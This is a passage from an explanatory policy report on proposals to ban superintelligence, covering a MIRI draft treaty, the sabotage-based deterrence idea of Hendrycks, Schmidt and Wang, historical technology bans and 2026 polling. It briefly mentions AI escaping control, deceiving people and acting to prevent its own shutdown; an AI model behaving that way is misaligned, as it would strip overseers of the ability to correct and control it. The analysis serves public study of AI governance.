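This power is broader than it first appears, because anyone who breaks the training limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A government could argue that Article XII applied even to the secret translation model in the earlier example. The proportionality requirement should rule out an airstrike in that case, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

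Non-parties would have a stronger legal objection because they would not have agreed to the treaty. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat could make it necessary to act in advance, but many governments would probably reject such a broad interpretation.

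Scher and colleagues point out that countries already behave this way without treaties that mention it. Their examples include Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They prefer to state the threat openly so that it deters people and is governed by rules. But Iran, the target in both examples, had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in the United States, China or Russia could start a nuclear war, and the article has no separate rules for such cases.

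### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI agreement would have no end date. Article XV would let a member leave if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from earlier arms treaties. The member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under Miotti and Wasil's draft.

During those 12 months, the country would have to prove that it could not develop or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to send all its clusters above the 16-chip limit, and equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, to places the Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such demanding exit terms.

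These terms would prevent a country from using membership to build up a chip industry and then leaving with it. They might also discourage countries from joining, because a country that signed and later left would lose chips it could have kept by never signing. For the United States, leaving lawfully would mean giving up the data centres that much of its technology industry depends on. A government with strong enough reasons to leave might refuse to hand over its chips, as Scher and colleagues recognise when they discuss North Korea.

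Stronger safeguards have been suggested but are not in the draft agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's computing clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

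### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build an AI that could dominate the world or escape control. Each will disable the other's project first, and knowing this should deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

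A government could start by spying on a rival's AI company and then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the computers, cooling or power supply of the company's data centres, and finally use missiles or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that building a data centre underground would protect it, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies or hackers could still get in.

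Some critics have little confidence in a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want many of the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. These critics think governments would break a treaty that had neither verification nor the threat of force. The MIRI agreement has both, so this criticism applies much more to a simple pledge.

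The two plans are more alike than they first appear. Hendrycks and colleagues welcome inspections, because a country that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to be attacked. To protect secrets, they suggest that an AI could examine a rival's code and report only whether the project was dangerous. They also propose joint off-switches and agreements not to fortify data centres. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence, but not to prevent it for decades.

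The MIRI agreement differs from deterrence mainly in that it would set a limit in advance. Governments would know that training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP were forbidden, and could show inspectors that they had not carried one out. Under deterrence, each government would decide for itself when a rival's project had become "destabilizing". Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their intentions clear, but an ordinary commercial project could still alarm a nervous rival. A company could also become dangerous gradually, without ever taking a step that seemed to justify a war.

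Faster AI progress would make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems that do their own research speed up progress tenfold. The American lead over China averages seven months, and at that speed the leader could make seven months' progress in three weeks. A rival would then have about three weeks to discover the change, agree on a response and carry out the sabotage before its disadvantage doubled.

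In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues described this deterrence as already the default. American companies have kept building more powerful models since then, so the threat has evidently not deterred them yet. It might still deter them if they came visibly close to superintelligence, but by then a rival might have very little time to act.

### What governments wanted in 2026

Neither essential country has publicly committed to anything like these treaties. According to Aguirre's account of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That month he also met leading technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

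Trump's rejection would rule out the MIRI agreement's technical body, at least for now, but it might still allow a direct arrangement with China, such as a hotline or advance notice of training runs.

China has been more open to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but its purpose was to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI, not to halt development. In 2024 China and the United States agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say the first stage of their proposal could build on this agreement, although it required neither country to stop training models.

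Other governments did more to promote common rules. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not among them. But President Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN the next day. On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, told the Security Council that they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

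France then led its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Neither the United States nor China signed.

The signatories promised mechanisms for shutting AI down, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The declaration, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption" and make advanced AI widely available, not to impose a ban.

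UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for more binding cooperation. In September, he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At the Barbados summit on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

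The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that the companies building AI had to be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Independent testing and shared information about incidents would provide some of what the MIRI appendix proposes for its first two stages, and would give a conditional treaty a way to detect danger, although Guterres did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. The UN would also give small countries more influence than MIRI's two-member Council would. But it could not force the United States or China to take part, since each can veto Security Council resolutions. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to negotiate the framework.

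## Has any technology been banned before it was built?

Governments have banned a few technologies before anyone built them or used them widely, but the great powers gave up little under most of the bans that lasted. Governments have also limited weapons and chemicals that already existed, and scientists have sometimes voluntarily given up dangerous experiments.

People who draft AI treaties rely heavily on this history. For almost every article of the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues list earlier treaties with similar provisions, but they warn that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher used the same examples to answer people who think regulating AI is crazy, but said that regulation would not be easy.

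### Blinding lasers

MIRI's main precedent for stopping a new technology is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which governments adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people permanently and states to transfer them to anyone, but it does not forbid making them.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four meetings of experts and then campaigned for a ban. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour, and only the United States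 opposed having a protocol at all.

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. At the time, the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch warned that these weapons could spread quickly to guerrillas and terrorists as well as armies. After the group's campaign and letters from members of Congress, the Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September and cancelled the Army's laser in October. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product too.

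The ban was narrow, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide weapons, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation, later told a meeting held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that the narrow scope had helped to win over reluctant states. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol has no system for checking compliance.

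The negotiators of the ban on blinding lasers had some of the same trouble with definitions as people who want to ban superintelligence. An early draft covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and under that reading a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The Red Cross persuaded the negotiators to include weapons for which blinding was only one function.

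Some delegations also insisted on defining blindness numerically. They chose a standard scale for sharpness of vision, although an eye specialist had explained that it measures the blurring caused by cataracts, not retinal damage from lasers. Like a limit on training computation, the number was a poor measure of harm but was definite enough for governments to check.

The protocol on blinding lasers took effect in 1998 and now has more than 100 parties. No army appears to have used the weapons on a large scale since. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls it the first ban in over a century on the use of a weapon that had not yet been widely deployed. But the technology already existed. British warships had carried a laser designed to dazzle in the early 1980s. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, considers the military value of blinding lasers limited. The protocol shows that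 governments can act before a disaster, but not that they would give up a weapon they badly wanted.

### Bombs in orbit, on the seabed and from balloons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the ban. Both had launched satellites and exploded nuclear bombs in space, so they could have built such weapons, but land-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate.

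The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. It lets members visit one another's bases on the Moon, but not inspect satellites. The Soviet Union came very close to breaking the ban by testing and deploying a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle around the Earth. The American government decided that this did not violate the treaty. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

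The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans states from placing weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Members may observe one another's activities and, if doubts remain, arrange a joint inspection. No state appears to have broken the treaty, but it was easy to follow because submarines remained legal, and they can carry the same missiles while moving around to avoid an attack.

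The ban on dropping explosives from balloons was much less successful. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia and several other countries wanted a permanent ban, but the American delegate William Crozier persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that future aircraft might be accurate enough to make wars shorter and less destructive. Austria had sent balloon bombs against Venice in 1849, but nobody had a useful bomber yet in 1899.

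The declaration had no means of checking compliance, and it stopped applying to a war once a non-signatory entered it. It expired in 1905, and when a second conference renewed it in 1907, France, Germany, Russia and Japan stayed out. By then aeroplanes were improving quickly. Italy, which had also stayed out, bombed Ottoman forces in Libya from an aeroplane in 1911, and both sides in the First World War bombed cities.

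The declaration's history shows a risk of temporary bans. The technology became valuable within five years, and governments had not planned for that.

### Human cloning

Bans on human reproductive cloning are closer to a ban on superintelligence because they forbid people to create something, not just to use it. The bans followed the announcement in February 1997 that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. The technique was far from ready for use in people, since it had taken 277 reconstructed eggs to produce one live lamb.

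Religious groups, doctors and many governments opposed cloning people, and hardly anyone with money or power wanted to do it. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Dozens of countries have passed their own bans. Britain's 2001 law allowed up to ten years in prison.

Attempts to agree a worldwide treaty against cloning humans failed, even though almost every government wanted to ban the cloning of babies. France and Germany proposed banning only that, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34. The United States still has no federal law specifically against reproductive cloning.

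Enforcement of cloning bans depends on national police and medical regulators, not international inspectors, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious movement announced one in 2002 but never let anyone test the claim. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, so biological difficulty is probably not the only obstacle. People also have less incentive to clone a baby than to build a powerful AI, which could make a company a fortune. Cloning offers parents little that other fertility treatments don't, and a doctor who tried it would risk a deformed child and a ruined career.

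### What treaty drafters borrow from existing limits

Most of MIRI's precedents concern weapons or chemicals that countries already had. The table shows the main feature that each supports.

| Agreement | Feature it supports |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A limit below what countries already have, and declared inventories |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | A numerical limit, in this case 150 kilotons |
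| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Peaceful use in return for inspections, with controls on exports |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared factories and challenge inspections |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | National laws that make private companies comply |

The Washington Naval Treaty made the largest navies scrap dozens of major warships, which it listed by name, and capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those instead. AI developers might likewise respond to a limit on training computation by putting more effort into better methods. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

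A numerical limit also does not prevent disputes if nobody can measure the number accurately. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests until 1990, because they could not agree how to verify it. Before then, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based on seismic measurements that other experts thought overestimated the size of the explosions.

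Challenge inspections are largely untested, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested one in the first 25 years after it took effect in 1997. Inspectors did more through routine inspections, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, so complete declarations and honest governments matter as much as the right to inspect.

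MIRI has also changed which parts of these treaties it copies. The earlier draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, borrowed the structure of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. A conference of all members would elect ten members of a 15-seat council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats. Most decisions would need only a majority. The two-member council in the later agreement departs much further from precedent.

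A ban that lasts only until certain conditions are met also has little precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed comparable treaties and found none that specified when the whole agreement should end because it had succeeded. The treaties mostly set out how a single country could leave. Negotiators could copy many of the inspection clauses from earlier treaties, but would have to invent the conditions for lifting the ban.

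### How countries broke or avoided the rules

India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. It conducted its first nuclear test in 2006.

Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb while it was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared, and discovered the work at other sites only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared activities.

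In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined three types of nuclear treaty and found that the strongest widely used verification system for each had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors did. This improvement gives Baker "qualified optimism" about verifying limits on AI that needs a great deal of computation.

Governments also have to stop a violation once they find it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the nuclear comparison often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's difficulty in enforcing its rules. For example, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declarations in 1992, but the country still tested a bomb 14 years later. A secret AI project might leave other governments much less time to act.

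The worst failure was under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

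The Soviet programme had a huge workforce, yet it ran for about 15 years before one of its leading scientists told the West about it. This weakens the case for proposals that rely on whistleblowers to reveal secret AI projects. An AI project could employ far fewer people, though it might need a large data centre that satellites could see.

Treaties can be useful even when a country violates them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* points out that almost no state now claims to have biological weapons, and that respectable scientists could not admit to working on them. A similar general decline in work on superintelligence would be less reassuring, because supporters of a ban fear that a single violation could be fatal.

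### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful agreement on MIRI's list. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments signed a general convention in 1985 that promised research and cooperation, and the protocol set specific limits two years later. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and none has withdrawn.

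Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Violations were also detectable from far away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

Scher doubts that AI would be as easy to restrict as CFCs because much more money is involved, comparing the CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. Nvidia's sales alone were still about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 times the size of the CFC market before adjusting for inflation. In addition, no substitute could do everything that investors hope superintelligence will do.

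### Scientists who stopped themselves

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, but not the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms.

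As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause, but it lasted only about seven months and few companies had money at stake. The US government, which paid for much of the research, soon turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants. It relaxed them over the next few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause, but a weaker one for a pause that might last for decades.

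A more recent campaign concerns mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms. Scientists might one day build bacteria from the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror life unless convincing evidence showed it would be safe.

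Mirror bacteria resemble superintelligence in several ways. They do not exist, an accident might be irreversible, and the burden of proof falls on people who want to build them. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and the bacteria have no obvious use that would justify the risk. Researchers can also keep making individual mirror molecules for medicines. The AI companies closest to superintelligence have far more to lose by stopping than these researchers do.

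Restraint may be more common than these famous cases suggest. Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has listed about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many need more research. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, Maas mentions nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb that Edward Teller proposed, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most countries that considered or started nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. People tend to overlook such cases because unbuilt machines leave few traces, or because they assume afterwards that the machines would never have worked.

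This is a reasonable argument against the view that technology always advances whatever people decide. It is weaker evidence that a treaty could stop AI, because governments dropped many of these projects for other reasons, including cost and quarrels between officials. Maas also notes that AI lacks some conditions that helped in the past. Abandoned technologies often needed years of spending before they produced anything useful, and a single institution controlled the work. AI companies can sell each improved model on the way to superintelligence.

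### How superintelligence compares

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on how desirable and feasible a ban is. Desirability means a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it. The table compares four features that could make a ban easier.

| Technology | Value to those who would give it up | Possible makers | Substitutes | Detection |
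|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Several countries | Ordinary weapons | Hard |
| Weapons in orbit or on the seabed | Low | Two countries at first | Other missiles | Partly possible |
| Human cloning | Low | Many laboratories | Fertility treatment | Hard before birth |
| CFCs | High | Few large companies | Affordable | Easy from the air |
| Superintelligence | Very high, if controllable | Few companies for now | Only for some uses | Easy only for large sites |

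Easy detection of violations was evidently not essential, since the bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have held fairly well without it. The successful bans all covered technologies that were easy to give up, either because few people wanted them or because something else could replace them.

By this measure, superintelligence is a poor candidate for a ban. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Péczeli (2024) thinks arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but cannot limit their development.

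Scher replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. If leaders believed this, they would see superintelligence more as they see mirror bacteria, and would lose little by banning it. But they would also have to give up the more powerful AI they could have built and controlled before reaching superintelligence. The negotiators in Vienna could ban blinding lasers without banning range-finders, but nobody knows where to draw the equivalent line for AI.

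The best precedent for giving up something valuable is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's nuclear missiles, partly because each expected the other to respond by building more missiles. When the Soviet Union built a forbidden radar in Siberia, American satellites found it, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to take it down. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States decided it needed such defences and withdrew. A similar agreement on AI would also depend on both countries continuing to believe that the race made them less safe.

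Few organizations could try to build superintelligence for now, which makes a ban easier to keep, but this advantage will shrink if better methods let more people build powerful AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that agreements become harder to keep when more people have access to a technology, especially if one violation encourages others. It also describes broad bans on AI as unlikely to succeed, though a ban on superintelligence would be narrower.

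Specialised AI could substitute for only part of what a general system offers. Inspectors could detect a huge data centre but not a new training method on a laptop.

Governments may also find it hard to fear a technology they have never seen. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had watched nuclear weapons destroy cities before governments discussed international control, and that future technologies may not give such a warning. Even after Hiroshima, the American plan for international control failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without a new disaster, but the Red Cross could show what blinded soldiers looked like by putting a photograph of men blinded by gas in the First World War on its brochure cover.

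## Who has signed, and what does the public think?

The campaign against superintelligence has so far relied more on individuals than on governments. Individuals have added more than 70,000 signatures to a one-sentence call for a ban. By comparison, 25 governments had spoken in favour of banning blinding lasers before negotiators agreed to the ban. Polls suggest that most Americans don't want companies to build superintelligence now, but few choose a ban when pollsters offer safety rules as an alternative.

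### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, although its website now dates the press release to March 2026. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should not be lifted until scientists widely agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute wanted to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

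More than 800 people had signed by the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The institute reported over 15,000 signatures that evening, and its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 by the end of the month. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first ten days. Anyone can sign online, so the total probably depends mostly on publicity, and the range of well-known signatories is more informative.

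Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed, as did Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Hardin's list of signatories includes people who rarely support the same cause, such as Steve Bannon, who was President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. It also includes Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the highest-ranking American military officer under Presidents Bush and Obama. The religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson and Prince Harry signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

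The institute's lists of notable signatories do not include the head of any leading AI company, but they do include Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which did not call for a halt to any AI development. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on something their companies are trying to build. The ban would also bind their competitors, so fear of losing to a competitor does not fully explain their absence.

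### The institute's own poll

Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description before answering that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers thought such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

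Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The 64 per cent in the institute's campaign headline combines these two groups. Only 16 per cent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

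Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development to go as fast as possible, so it counts the roughly 11 per cent who would have left development to normal business processes and others who were ambivalent or unsure. The 64 per cent figure is a much better measure of opposition.

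The question was about how developers should proceed, so even the 64 per cent did not say governments should make superintelligence illegal. In a separate question, people rated several policies one at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. At least 37 per cent must have supported both (73 + 64 − 100), so many people did not treat them as alternatives.

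Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about AI. Of those who scored high, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who had heard about the dangers would therefore have scored higher, which may explain part of the difference.

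### Other polls

Campaign groups commissioned or ran several other polls. YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI, which published the figures in *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The AI Policy Institute ran a survey for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) that it wants more public oversight of AI and has a sister organisation that campaigns for this.

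Other polls came from organisations that do not campaign on AI. They include a Fox News survey described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Bryson Gillette also published a survey in autumn 2026, covered in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

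| Source and date | Who ran or commissioned it | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | British adults | Prohibit AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
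| Balara, December 2025 | Fox News | US registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same survey | Same | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
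| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | US adults | What should companies do about the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Bryson Gillette | 1,000 US registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Fortune, October 2026 | AP-NORC | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |

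Each campaign group found majority support for roughly the policy it favours, though this does not make the results wrong. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the answers were similar. This shows that the institute's sample of voters was reasonable, but YouGov used the same wording, so the repeat could not test whether the wording affected the answers.

Almost all these polls are American. In Britain, ControlAI also reported that 63 per cent would prohibit AI that can improve itself, which suggests that bans on superintelligence and on self-improving AI are about equally popular there. None of the polls covered China, whose participation the main treaty proposals require.

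### Ban, pause or regulate?

The AI Policy Institute's survey, *AI Toplines* (2026), is the best test of how support for a ban depends on the alternative. The ban it described would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than any in existence, until research had proved that such systems would be safe. Support for this ban was 63 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation, but fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative was "regulatory guardrails". The institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than asking for a prohibition.

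Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reasonably reply that the ban in the survey would stop all progress in AI capabilities, so a ban limited to superintelligence might be more popular. They can also point out that the guardrails were supposed to prevent AI from "evading human control", which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for a superintelligence. Respondents could therefore choose the main benefit of a ban without its drawbacks.

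In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48 per cent of respondents agreed with this but also preferred guardrails to a ban. They may have seen proof of control as a safety rule, much as Russell describes the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The 82 per cent figure may also be too high, since people tend to agree with a statement when pollsters give no argument against it.

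Quinnipiac similarly found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, but only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about two-thirds of voters supported the American bill that combines a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. This figure does not show how many people would support each measure separately.

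### China and lost benefits

Support for regulation seems to hold even when pollsters mention foreign competition. In the Fox News poll, only about a fifth of voters preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. When Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, without naming a rival, only 9 per cent chose speed. All three polls were about careful development or rules, so they do not show whether a ban would be as popular.

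The AI Policy Institute also asked about shared international standards, after telling respondents that China might continue "developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five per cent were in favour and 26 per cent against. Mandatory testing before release had more support, with 71 per cent in favour and 13 per cent against. The questions differed in other ways too, so the mention of China may not explain the gap.

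Republicans might be harder to persuade if a ban meant the United States lost its lead in AI. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans considered it important for the country to be the leader in AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. But YouGov (2026) found that majorities in both parties, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly.

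The survey for the Future of Life Institute gives some evidence of how people weigh the benefits that a ban could delay or prevent. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58 per cent said the same about ending disease, ageing and death. Many of these people must also have been among the 64 per cent who opposed developing it under current conditions. But the survey did not ask whether they would accept a specific loss, such as a cancer treatment arriving ten years later.

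The closest evidence on public support for a treaty comes from a survey about autonomous weapons. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, and 74 per cent supported an international ban on these weapons after considering arguments on both sides. People may find it easier to support such a ban than a ban on superintelligence that would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

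### How much do voters care?

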